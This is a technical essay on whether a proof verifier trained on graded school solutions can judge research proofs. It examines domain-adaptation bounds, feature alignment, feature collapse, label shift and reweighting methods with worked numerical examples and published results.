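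One theorem shows that for any method and any number of examples, some labelling of the hard points gives the method a hard error of at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%. A small divergence and covariate shift therefore don't guarantee a low hard error. A second theorem shows that a small joint error and covariate shift don't guarantee it either. A small divergence and a small joint error together are enough, even without covariate shift. This is a problem for the verifier's developers because they cannot measure the joint error.

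These theorems are pessimistic, because they choose the worst labelling for each method, and real problems needn't be like that. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead give every possible world a prior probability. The best method then rules out the worlds that don't fit the data and, for each hard input, picks the answer with the most remaining probability. For problems with two possible answers, they show that every method satisfies

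average hard error ≥ U²/4 + e²

where e is the error of the best method and U is the average uncertainty about a hard answer, in bits, after seeing the data. The error is an average over the worlds that remain.

If the two worlds in the square are equally likely, then U = 1 and e = 0.5, so the lower limit is 50%. If the developers have good reason to give the first world a probability of 90%, then e = 0.1, U is about 0.47, and the limit falls to about 6.5%. The best method's expected error is then 10%, down from 50% entirely because of what the developers knew beforehand. More school solutions wouldn't reduce this error, since they would be the same in both worlds.

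### How training raises the term it cannot see

Once training settles on a representation φ, the only predictors left are those of the form f(φ(x)). The divergence is a maximum over pairs of predictors, so it can't be larger over this smaller set than over the full set. The joint error is a minimum over predictors, so it can't be smaller. Johansson and colleagues state this as a proposition that holds for any φ.

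Feature alignment rewards only reducing divergence. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that the joint error depends on the model when φ is also learned, so assuming a small joint error may be reasonable for the raw texts but wrong for the trained network's vectors.

Covariate shift can fail in the same way. Among hard problems with vector z, the share whose right answer is 1 is

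p_hard(1 | z) = average of p(1 | x) over all x with φ(x) = z, weighted by p_hard(x)

The share among easy problems is the same average weighted by p_easy(x). Even if each text's right answer is the same in both piles, the two averages can differ because the piles contain different mixtures of the texts that φ merges. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the problems at z = 0.8 all have the answer 1 in the easy pile and 0 in the hard pile. The averages are sure to agree for every mixture only if φ never merges problems with different answers.

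Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound whose third term is the distance between the easy and hard labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift, but covariate shift and matched distributions are enough only if both hold in the same space. In the one-dimensional example, covariate shift holds for the inputs, but the distributions match only after the map, where the two labelling rules are as far apart as they can be.

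Johansson and colleagues trained DANN on images of digits, froze its representation, and then trained a new head with labels for the hard images. The new head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on hard labels, so the representation had kept most of the information needed to tell the hard digits apart. But this result doesn't rule out the failure in Zhao and colleagues' example, where a new head trained on hard labels would make no errors even though no single head can do well on both the easy and the hard problems.

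### A bound with a term for information loss

Johansson and colleagues' Theorem 2 separates what the developers can estimate from what they can't. For errors that count as 0 or 1, it says

hard error ≤ weighted easy error + support gap + information loss

The weighted easy error counts each easy example w(z) times, where w(z) is p_hard(z)/p_easy(z) if the easy density is at least ε and 1 otherwise. The support gap is the support sufficiency divergence, which measures the hard data in places where easy data are scarce. The information loss is

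η = average over hard problems of (hard error rate at φ(x) − easy error rate at φ(x))

where both rates refer to the same head. It is the extra error that arises because the hard problems at a vector have different answers from the easy ones there.

The proof first assumes that the hard problems at each vector have the same mixture of right answers as the easy ones. Where easy data are plentiful, reweighting them then gives the hard error exactly. Where they are scarce, the proof assumes the worst about any hard data in excess of the easy data, which gives the support gap. Removing the first assumption adds η.

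Developers can estimate the weighted easy error and the support gap from easy labels and unlabelled hard vectors, though estimating densities is difficult when a vector has hundreds of numbers. They need hard labels to estimate the information loss, η. In both counterexamples, the harmful representation has an information loss of 1 and a value of 0 for the other two terms. The good representation in the square has 0 for all three.

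The weighting can itself do harm when η is large. This example is adapted from Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility paper. Suppose the easy vectors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the answer 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the answer 1 elsewhere. The hard vectors all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the head answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, so the head answers 0 on every hard problem. Weighted training moves the threshold to 1, so the head answers 1 on all of them. If the hard problems have the same answer as the easy ones around them, weighting cuts the hard error from 100% to 0%. If φ has instead placed hard problems with the answer 0 between 0.9 and 1, weighting raises the hard error from 0% to 100%. The easy labels and unlabelled vectors are identical in both cases.

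### Folding one cell into another

A calculation with four cells shows how a representation can make the bound look better while the verifier gets worse. Each cell is a group of problems that the network gives the same vector.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy problems | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of hard problems | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Error on easy problems | 2% | 5% | 10% | unknown |

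With ε = 0.1, only D lacks enough easy data, so the support gap is 0.4. The part of the bound that the developers can observe is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 = 0.442

Now suppose further training changes φ so that the problems in D get the same vector as those in A. Cell A then has half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones, and nothing is uncovered:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0 = 0.050

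The observable bound has fallen from 44.2% to 5.0%. If the folded problems really are like those in A, the verifier errs on 2% of them and 5.0% is the true hard error. But suppose the head's answer for A is wrong for 90% of them, while the other hard problems keep the error rates in the table. The true hard error is then

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.402

The information loss is 0.402 − 0.050 = 0.352. This equals the share of folded problems times their excess error, 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.02). The original bound of 44.2% was a fair warning about these problems, and the fold removed it without solving any of them.

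Folding D into A gives the lowest observable bound because A contains the familiar problems that the verifier handles best. Folding D into B would give a bound of 6.2%, and folding it into C would give 8.2%. Feature alignment also favours A here, because A has the most surplus easy data to match with hard data. Neither the bound nor the alignment depends on whether the answers agree.

### A fallacy that resembles a valid step

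A school solution might reorder the terms of a finite sum, which a teacher accepts because it never changes the total. A research proof might do the same with the infinite series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose total is about 0.693. But putting two negative terms after each positive one lowers the total to about 0.347. A proof that assumes the total stays the same is wrong, even though the step reads almost exactly like the valid one.

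A representation might record that the author reordered a sum but not whether the sum was finite. This omission wouldn't reduce accuracy on school solutions if all their sums are finite. DANN would tend to cause it, because an infinite series is good evidence that a text came from the research pile, and removing that evidence helps the two piles match.

If 98% of the school solutions at the resulting vector are correct, the head will accept everything there. If only 10% of the research proofs there are correct, the head will be wrong about the other 90%, as with cell D. Some research proofs reorder series that can validly be reordered, so merging those proofs with the school solutions does no harm. The developers would need verdicts on the research proofs, or some knowledge of infinite series, to see that the other merges are harmful.

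### Feature collapse

Researchers who study uncertainty treat the same kind of merging as a failure, because they want a network to recognize unfamiliar inputs and refer them to an expert instead of answering with unwarranted confidence. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave each class a central point in representation space and measured the distance from a new input's vector to the nearest one. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This method fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same vectors as familiar ones. The paper's term for this is feature collapse.

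Ordinary training can cause this even without a penalty for differences between piles. In their illustration, an input has two numbers, both usually within a few units of zero, and the answer depends almost entirely on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, so it treats (1, 1000) like (1, 0), although nothing like (1, 1000) occurred in training. The training labels would be the same whether the second number was a medical measurement, where 1000 should raise an alarm, or the temperature on a distant planet, where ignoring it is correct.

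Some training objectives directly encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines networks whose head is a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new vector and the training vectors and becomes less certain far from them. Once the network fits the labels well, the part of the loss left to reduce is the log determinant of a table of similarities between training vectors, with some noise added. For two vectors with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². Its logarithm is about 0.19 when k = 0 and −1.47 when k = 0.99, so the loss falls as the vectors move together.

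A two-dimensional example shows the result, with two clusters of training points and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a single line. One point from an area with no training data landed on top of the training data.

Accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal a harmful merge. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes networks that performed equally well on a small test problem, although one of them had collapsed features. Similarly, even excellent results on new school solutions are no evidence that the verifier has avoided such a merge.

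Mapping hard problems to the same vectors as easy ones is considered a success in feature alignment but a failure in uncertainty research. Which view is right depends on whether the merged problems have the same answers. An alarm on the verifier could use distance in representation space to send unfamiliar proofs to a referee, but successful feature alignment would disable it. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as impossible in principle once they overlap with familiar ones in that space.

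### Keeping different inputs apart

The usual remedy for feature collapse is to limit how much φ can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

This is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The lower limit stops the network from merging inputs that differ in meaningful ways, and the upper limit stops it from being too sensitive to meaningless changes (*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, 2022).

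In their 2021 study, van Amersfoort and colleagues used residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and capped how much each layer can stretch its input. They trained two kinds of model on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested how well the models separated new CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
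|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL, detection score | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| SV-DKL, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN, detection score | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| GPDNN, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

The first model classified photographs well but could not distinguish them from house numbers. The constrained models also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, repeats a warning from earlier work that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

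A softer version adds a penalty when the output responds too little or too much to small changes in the input. The 2020 study found that penalizing only excessive sensitivity was not enough, which makes sense because a network that gives every input the same vector has no sensitivity to penalize. Penalizing both extremes worked well in practice. But the researchers call their explanation for this speculative, since the penalty doesn't control sensitivity in every direction and collapse should still be mathematically possible.

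The constraint poses a more basic problem for easy-to-hard transfer because it prevents harmless merges as well as harmful ones. If L₁ is 0.5 and a research proof is at least 2 units from every school solution, the proof's vector must be at least 1 unit from every school solution's vector.

Much also depends on the distance d. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that it should measure differences in meaning, not differences between individual pixels. In a proof, for example, renaming every variable changes much of the text but leaves the argument intact, while changing "finite" to "infinite" alters one word and may invalidate the proof. A constraint based on the raw text would preserve the first difference far more strongly than the second. Defining the right distance would require solving much of the verifier's problem.

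### Reconstruction and invertible encoders

Another option is to train a second network to reconstruct the input from φ(x) and penalize reconstruction errors. Johansson and colleagues suggest this because they conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, information loss grows as φ becomes less invertible. If the second network could rebuild a whole proof from the verifier's vector, that vector would still encode the word "infinite".

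In practice the penalty may not preserve every feature that matters. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested it on image networks and found that some features unhelpful for classification could still collapse completely. Bi-Lipschitz constraints did reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Reconstruction would probably be even less reliable for long texts. If the validity of a 2,000-word proof depends on one word, a network could lose that word and still have a word error of only 0.05%.

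Keeping more information can also hurt. In the same study, forcing a network trained on plain digits to encode colour reduced its accuracy on coloured digits. Ignoring colour was correct there, as ignoring notation would be for the verifier.

An invertible encoder goes further and discards nothing. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image network that keeps all its input information until the final classification stage, yet performs as well on ImageNet as similar non-invertible networks. With such an encoder, η is zero, but an injective map cannot create overlap where there was none, so the support gap stays as large as it was for the raw texts.

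The head can also fail to use information the encoder has kept. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows this with an invertible network, combining the class scores from one image with all the remaining features from another and running the network backwards to produce a new image. By construction, the network gives the new image the first image's class scores, whatever the other features are.

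A near-invertible encoder can hide the same failure from the developers. Adding a second coordinate equal to 0.001x to Zhao and colleagues' map gives every input its own vector, so η is zero. The support gap is 1 because the vectors for easy and hard problems no longer overlap. But the two sets of vectors are only about 0.002 apart, so an MMD penalty with a bandwidth of 1 would be practically zero. A head that ignores the second coordinate still gets every easy problem right and every hard one wrong. Developers can use the theorem to detect this failure only if they measure the support gap finely enough to see the separation.

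### Knowing which differences to ignore

The remaining option is to decide in advance which inputs the network may merge. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) suggest building known invariances into the network. Convolutional networks do this for position, since a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. The verifier's developers could safely merge proofs that differ only in variable names, typesetting or the order of independent lemmas. Mathematicians can justify these merges without grading any research proofs.

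The list would probably be too short. It would remove some superficial differences, but it wouldn't match the representation of a forty-step proof to that of a three-step solution. Matching those requires a claim about which arguments are equivalent, which is close to the judgment the verifier is supposed to learn.

*Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* replaces the joint error with assumptions about the problem. Roughly, inputs with the same answer should form connected groups, groups with different answers should be well separated, and φ should be smooth. The resulting bound can guarantee correct answers on some hard problems even where there are no easy data. Zhao and colleagues' example violates these assumptions because the right answer changes in the middle of an unbroken stretch of hard inputs. Proofs may violate them too, since changing one word can make a valid proof invalid.

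If the developers can get a few expert verdicts, they should use some to check research proofs that the model represents like school solutions. If the verifier is wrong on 90% of these proofs, the chance that it gets five randomly chosen ones all right is 1 in 100,000. If it is wrong on 10%, they would need 22 verdicts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one error. A small sample can therefore catch a severe merge but would easily miss a milder one.

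In both counterexamples, the right answer is 1 for half the problems in each pile, so a map can match the piles without merging problems that have different answers. This is impossible if research proofs are correct less often than school solutions.

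## When the share of correct answers changes with difficulty

Students and AI systems usually get fewer problems right as the problems get harder. Suppose 90% of the school solutions are correct but only 30% of the research proofs are. If φ gives the two sets the same distribution of vectors, the verifier must accept both at the same rate, so it must be wrong about many solutions in at least one set.

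A label shift is a change in how often each answer is right. Some researchers use the term only when the inputs with a given answer also stay the same. The broader sense fits the verifier better, because the narrower one would require correct research proofs to look just like correct school solutions.

### Counting the errors

Let a be the share of solutions that the verifier accepts. The head's output depends only on the vectors, so if the vectors have the same distribution in both piles, a is the same for both.

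Take 100 school solutions, 90 of them correct. Each wrong verdict changes the number of acceptances by one, so a verifier that accepts only 70 has made at least 20 mistakes. In general, the error in a pile is at least the gap between the share that is correct and the share that the verifier accepts:

easy error + hard error ≥ |0.9 − a| + |a − 0.3| ≥ 0.6

Training on school labels pushes the acceptance rate a towards 0.9. A verifier that makes no errors on school solutions accepts 90% of the research proofs. Since only 30% of the research proofs are correct, it is wrong about at least 60% of them. With an easy error of 2%, the hard error is at least 58%. Rejecting every research proof would give an error of 30%.

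A partial match also forces errors. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors, which is the largest difference in their probabilities of falling in any one region. The acceptance rates can differ by at most δ, so the joint error is at least 0.6 − δ. A verifier can avoid all errors only if δ is at least 0.6.

If the verifier were always right, a domain classifier could label every accepted solution "school" and every rejected one "research". It would be right about the 90% of school solutions that are correct and the 70% of research proofs that are incorrect, or 80% overall. DANN trains the encoder to lower that accuracy to 50%, which it can do only by making some of the verifier's verdicts wrong.

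*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al.) gives the same argument for the case of zero error on easy data. In its example, half of the labelled pictures show dogs and half show cats, while the unlabelled pictures are 25% dogs and 75% cats. If a classifier gets every labelled picture right and its representations have the same distribution in both sets, it can get at most 75% of the unlabelled pictures right.

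A version of this result also appears in research on fairness. Demographic parity requires a decision rule to approve two groups of people at the same rate. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that one or both groups must then have an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' true rates. For the verifier's two piles, that minimum would be 30%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) concludes that representations that better satisfy demographic parity have a larger joint error. Equal approval rates may be worth some errors when the groups are people, but the verifier's developers have no reason to want equal rates for the two piles.

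### The bound of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q is 0 bits if they are equal and 1 bit if they have no overlap. If the share of correct answers is 0.9 in P and 0.3 in Q, the average share is 0.6. The KL divergences of P and Q from the average distribution are about 0.326 and 0.265 bits, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is their mean, about 0.296 bits.

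The proof uses the square root of this divergence, d, which obeys the triangle inequality.

1. Start from the distribution of right answers in the easy pile. Go from there to the verifier's verdicts on the easy pile, then to its verdicts on the hard pile, then to the right answers in the hard pile. By the triangle inequality, these three distances add up to at least d_answers, the direct distance between the easy and hard right answers.
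2. The data-processing inequality states that applying the same function to two sets of data cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. The head is such a function, so the distance between the two sets of verdicts is at most d_vectors, the distance between the two sets of vectors.
3. Within each pile, the distance between verdicts and right answers is at most the square root of the error.

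Together these steps give

d_answers ≤ d_vectors + √(easy error) + √(hard error)

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so whenever d_answers is at least as large as d_vectors,

easy error + hard error ≥ ½ (d_answers − d_vectors)²

With perfectly matched vectors, the verifier's joint error is therefore at least ½ × 0.296 = 0.148. This bound is correct but much weaker than the 0.6 from counting. With two possible answers and a perfect match, the counting bound is always at least twice as large, because the divergence is never larger than the difference in shares. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

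The result also extends to methods that use separate encoders for easy and hard data. A second encoder doesn't help because the head still receives the same distribution of vectors from the easy data as from the hard data, so it accepts the same share of each.

In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional counterexample, the share of correct answers is the same for easy and hard problems, so their theorem and counting both give a lower bound of 0. The joint error is still 1 because the map reverses the hard answers, so equal shares don't make feature alignment safe.

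### Full overlap with unequal densities

Consider a representation with only two possible vectors, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones.

| | "Correct" vector | "Incorrect" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of school solutions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of research proofs | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The school solutions cover both vectors, so the representations overlap fully, and a head that reads off the answer makes no errors in either pile. The lower bounds don't apply because the densities are unequal, with a total variation distance of exactly 0.6.

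A penalty for unequal densities would count against this verifier even though it is perfect. To match the densities without moving the school solutions, training would have to move wrong proofs, making up 60% of the research set, from the "incorrect" vector to the "correct" one.

Nobody knows how to compute this representation, since it already contains the answers. The example shows only that the forced errors come from requiring equal densities, not from overlap itself.

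### Digits that disappear from the hard data

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS (handwritten digits from American mail) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), which contain the ten digits in different proportions. In four transfers between them, accuracy on the unlabelled collection peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled collection kept rising.

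This is what we would expect from the bound, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Merging images of different digits can lower accuracy even when the proportions are equal, so it could produce a similar curve.

Johansson and colleagues controlled the shares directly by using MNIST as both the easy and the hard data, then removing one digit after another from the hard data. The easy data still covered every remaining hard image, so training on easy labels alone should have worked well, but DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits.

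Suppose the hard images include no 0s, 1s or 2s. About 30% of the labelled images still show those digits, so matching the two sets' representations perfectly requires placing about 30% of the hard images among them. A head that classifies every labelled digit correctly will then get all of those hard images wrong.

When the hard data were digits on photographs, DANN helped if only a few digits were missing, but as more were missing it eventually did no better than training on easy labels alone. The heads that Johansson and colleagues refitted with hard labels still did well. This is consistent with the counting argument, which limits only a single head used on both easy and hard data. If the representation puts some hard 6s among the labelled easy 0s, a refitted head can classify that region as "6". The developers have no hard labels, so they cannot refit the head.

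### Relaxed matching

Wu and colleagues propose to replace equal densities with a limit on their ratio:

p_hard(z) / p_easy(z) ≤ 1 + β for every vector z

With β = 0, the densities must be equal. A larger β allows hard vectors to be denser than easy ones up to a limit, but sets no limit on how much denser easy vectors can be. For the two-vector representation, the ratio of hard to easy density is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 at the "correct" vector and 0.7/0.1 = 7 at the "incorrect" one, so β has to be at least 6.

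A larger β weakens the guarantee. One term in Wu and colleagues' bound on hard error is (1 + β) times the easy error, because mistakes in a region that is rare among school solutions may be far more common among research proofs. With β = 6, an easy error of 2% adds 14% to the bound. If the developers first removed school solutions until half of those remaining were correct, the largest ratio would be 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. They could then use β = 0.4, and the same easy error would add only 2.8%.

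One of the paper's methods is a small change to DANN. In each batch, it ranks the labelled examples by how strongly the domain classifier scores them as unlabelled, and uses only the top 1/(1 + β) for matching. With β = 6 and 64 school solutions in a batch, it would match the research proofs to the 9 school solutions that most resemble them.

Wu and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, where the easy and hard sets each had two clusters, one for each answer. The answers were split 50/50 in the easy data and 10/90 in the hard data. Training on easy labels alone gave 89.4% accuracy on the hard data. DANN gave 59.1%, close to the 60% maximum possible when the easy and hard representations match perfectly and the model makes no errors on the easy data. Most of the relaxed versions reached more than 99% when β was 2 or 4, although one averaged only 66.4% at β = 2 and varied greatly from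 run to run.

They then removed half the digits from the hard data in transfers between MNIST and USPS. The last column below is for the sorting method with β = 4.

| Labelled → test data | Digits in test data | Easy labels only | DANN | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
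| USPS → MNIST | 0 to 4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5 to 9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

DANN was best only in the row where no digits were missing, and it did worse than easy labels alone in three of the four rows with missing digits. Relaxed matching beat easy labels alone in every row, but its accuracy depends on β. When half the digits are missing, the remaining digits are twice as common, so β = 1 should be just enough. Yet with β = 1 the sorting method got only 49.1% in the second row, about ten points worse than easy labels alone.

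Relaxed matching removes the need to merge problems with different answers, but training may merge them anyway. The reversing map in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample satisfies the relaxed condition for every β. Wu and colleagues rule out such maps by assuming connected groups, meaning that a chain of hard inputs with the same answer links nearly every hard input to one that could also occur in the easy data. In their example, the labelled pictures show small and medium-sized cats and dogs, the unlabelled pictures show medium-sized and large ones, and the medium-sized animals link the two sets.

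Difficulty comes in degrees too, so the developers could add unlabelled solutions of intermediate difficulty to the research solutions. This would take little work because nobody has to grade them. But each step in difficulty has to be small compared with the distance between correct and incorrect school solutions, and for proofs there may be no steps that small.

*Adversarial Support Alignment* penalizes vectors from either pile only when they lie far from the other pile's support, instead of comparing densities. In its experiments, this was more robust to label shift than other kinds of feature alignment. But because the penalty is symmetric, it also applies needlessly to school solutions that resemble no research proof.

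### Reweighting by estimated shares

The developers could also change the easy pile so that 30% of it is correct. Out of 10,000 school solutions, they would keep all 1,000 incorrect ones and 429 of the 9,000 correct ones. Or they could keep all 10,000 and give each correct solution a weight of 1/3 and each incorrect one a weight of 7. Matching the research proofs to this pile would no longer force any errors. But to do either, the developers need to know that 30% of the research proofs are correct, and they have no verdicts on research proofs.

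Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, estimate the shares from the model's own answers. They assume what they call generalized label shift:

p_easy(z | y) = p_hard(z | y) for every answer y

For the verifier, this means that correct solutions have the same distribution of vectors in both piles, and so do incorrect ones. The texts may look completely different, and the share of correct solutions may change by any amount. The two-vector representation satisfies this condition.

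If the condition holds, the verifier's error rates on correct and incorrect solutions are the same in both piles. Suppose it accepts 95% of the correct school solutions and 20% of the incorrect ones, and it accepts 42.5% of the research proofs. The share q of research proofs that are correct then follows from

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.425

which gives q = 0.30. With more than two answers, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve them approximately after each pass through the data, average the result with the previous weights, and use the new weights in the next pass.

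They also prove that under generalized label shift, the joint error is at most twice the larger of the error rates on easy problems, measured separately for each answer. For this verifier, the larger rate is the 20% on incorrect solutions, so the bound is 40%. Its actual joint error is 6.5% + 15.5% = 22%.

The method was tested on labelled data made unbalanced by keeping only 30% of the examples from half of the classes. VisDA, in the second row, shifts from synthetic images to real ones.

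| Unbalanced version of | Easy labels only | DANN | DANN with estimated shares | DANN with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 75.7% | 83.2% | about 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

In another 100 tasks, made from MNIST and USPS by dropping random digits from one of the two datasets, the reweighted version beat DANN every time, by an average of 6.55 percentage points. The gains were larger where the digit shares differed more between the datasets. Almost all of the benefit on unbalanced digits came from reweighting the examples in DANN's domain loss. With the true shares, that change alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%.

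However, these figures are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declined as training went on. But the verifier's developers would need labels on hard problems to know when to stop training.

Generalized label shift is also a stronger assumption than it may appear. If the verifier makes no errors on school solutions and the reweighted match is perfect, the verifier makes no errors on research proofs if and only if generalized label shift holds, so assuming it in this case amounts to assuming that the transfer succeeds. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) likewise argues that matching representations is insufficient and that correcting for generalized label shift is sufficient and necessary.

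### RLSbench

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison. It tested 13 methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and varied how common each answer was in the hard data, which gave 560 pairs of easy and hard data. Inputs with the same answer also differed between the easy and hard data, in ways that occur in existing benchmarks, such as a new hospital or a different drawing style.

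Most of the methods helped when the shares were similar. On images, under the most severe label shifts, every method did worse than training on easy labels alone except Noisy Student, which trains a model on its own predictions for the unlabelled data. So the problem also affects methods other than feature alignment.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method. The first balances the answers during training, using true labels for the easy data and the model's current predictions for the hard data. The second adjusts the trained classifier by multiplying its probability for each answer by that answer's estimated share of the hard data, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

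Suppose a verifier trained on balanced data gives a research proof a 60% chance of being correct. If 30% of research proofs are correct, the adjusted chance is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%

so the verdict changes from "correct" to "incorrect". *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives the underlying reason. Even if the inputs with each answer stay exactly the same, a change in the shares changes the probability that a given input has a given answer, and matching the inputs doesn't correct for this.

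The two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. They also did considerably better than the reweighted DANN of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which improved on ordinary DANN but often did worse than training on easy labels alone when the shift was severe. These results for reweighted DANN are less favourable than the original ones, possibly because Garg and colleagues used held-out easy data to decide when to stop training and had stronger baselines.

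No method was best everywhere. On text, the best method overall was to train on easy labels alone and then adjust the finished classifier to the estimated shares of correct answers.

### When difficulty changes the mix of mistakes

These corrections assume that solutions with the same verdict have similar vectors in both piles. RLSbench allows small departures from this, but notes that they are hard to measure and that the accuracy of the estimated shares depends on the kind of departure. The departures in RLSbench come mostly from changes of place, time and style, and difficulty may well cause larger ones. For example, a typical incorrect school solution might contain an arithmetic slip, while a typical incorrect research proof might leave a gap at the hardest step.

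Suppose every incorrect solution contains either a slip or a gap, and the verifier rejects 90% of the slips and 40% of the gaps in both piles. Only the mix changes with difficulty:

| | Slips among incorrect solutions | Gaps among incorrect solutions | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School solutions | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Research proofs | 10% | 90% | 55% |

The verifier still accepts 95% of the correct solutions in both piles. It therefore accepts 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 55% = 67% of the research proofs. The developers, assuming that it accepts 20% of the incorrect ones, would solve

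0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.67

and conclude that about 63% of the research proofs are correct. The true figure is 30%.

If the school pile is reweighted to 63% correct, and the match is then perfect with no errors on the easy proofs, the verifier will accept 63% of the research proofs. It will be wrong about at least 33% of them, slightly more than if it rejected them all.

Estimating the share again wouldn't reveal the mistake. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that once the error on easy data is zero and the reweighted easy representations match the hard ones perfectly, the estimate reproduces whatever weights the training used. The verifier now accepts 63% of the research proofs and makes no errors on school solutions, so the calculation gives 63% again.

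The developers could ask the teachers to record the type of each mistake, and treat slips and gaps as separate answers. The mix of slips and gaps could then change without making the estimate wrong, as long as the verifier can tell them apart reasonably well. But the method requires every answer to occur in the easy data, so it cannot estimate the share of a mistake that no school solution contains, such as misusing a theorem that schools don't teach.

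The opposite case, where the hard data lack some of the answers found in the easy data, is easier. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) adapts reweighting to this case. The developers would face it if the problems were so hard that none of the research proofs was correct.

It may be simplest to pay referees to estimate the share. If the true share were 30%, the estimate from a random sample of 39 proofs, the number that First Proof graded in its second batch, would be within about 14 percentage points of it in 95% of samples. This would require roughly 80 to 120 referee reports. Using the estimated share would greatly reduce the forced errors, but the verifier could still accept the wrong 30% of the proofs.

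The developers don't have to match representations. The method that did best on text in RLSbench trained only on labelled data, and most language models trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones had no penalty for representing the two differently. Their accuracy on the hard problems depends on what their representations already contain from pretraining.

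## What language models trained on easy problems show

Researchers can examine a language model's activations for overlap between easy and hard problems, or they can train the model on easy problems, test it on hard ones, and infer overlap from its accuracy. Most of the evidence is of the second kind, which is indirect because a head can also get hard problems right by extrapolating correctly into a region where it had no labels.

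### How much easy labels recover

Hase and colleagues tested models on hard questions after giving them no labelled examples, easy ones or hard ones. Their main measure is the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels also provide:

gap recovered = (accuracy with easy labels − accuracy with no labels) / (accuracy with hard labels − accuracy with no labels)

For example, Meta's Llama-2 70B answered 48.3% of college science and mathematics questions correctly with no examples in its prompt, 53.5% with ten high-school questions and answers, and 53.6% with ten college ones. The high-school examples raised accuracy by 5.2 points, 98% of the 5.3-point gain from the college examples.

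The table compares putting labeled examples in the prompt with using them to train a linear head on the model. Both methods leave the model's own weights unchanged. ARC contains school science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts. MMLU here means only the high-school and college questions.

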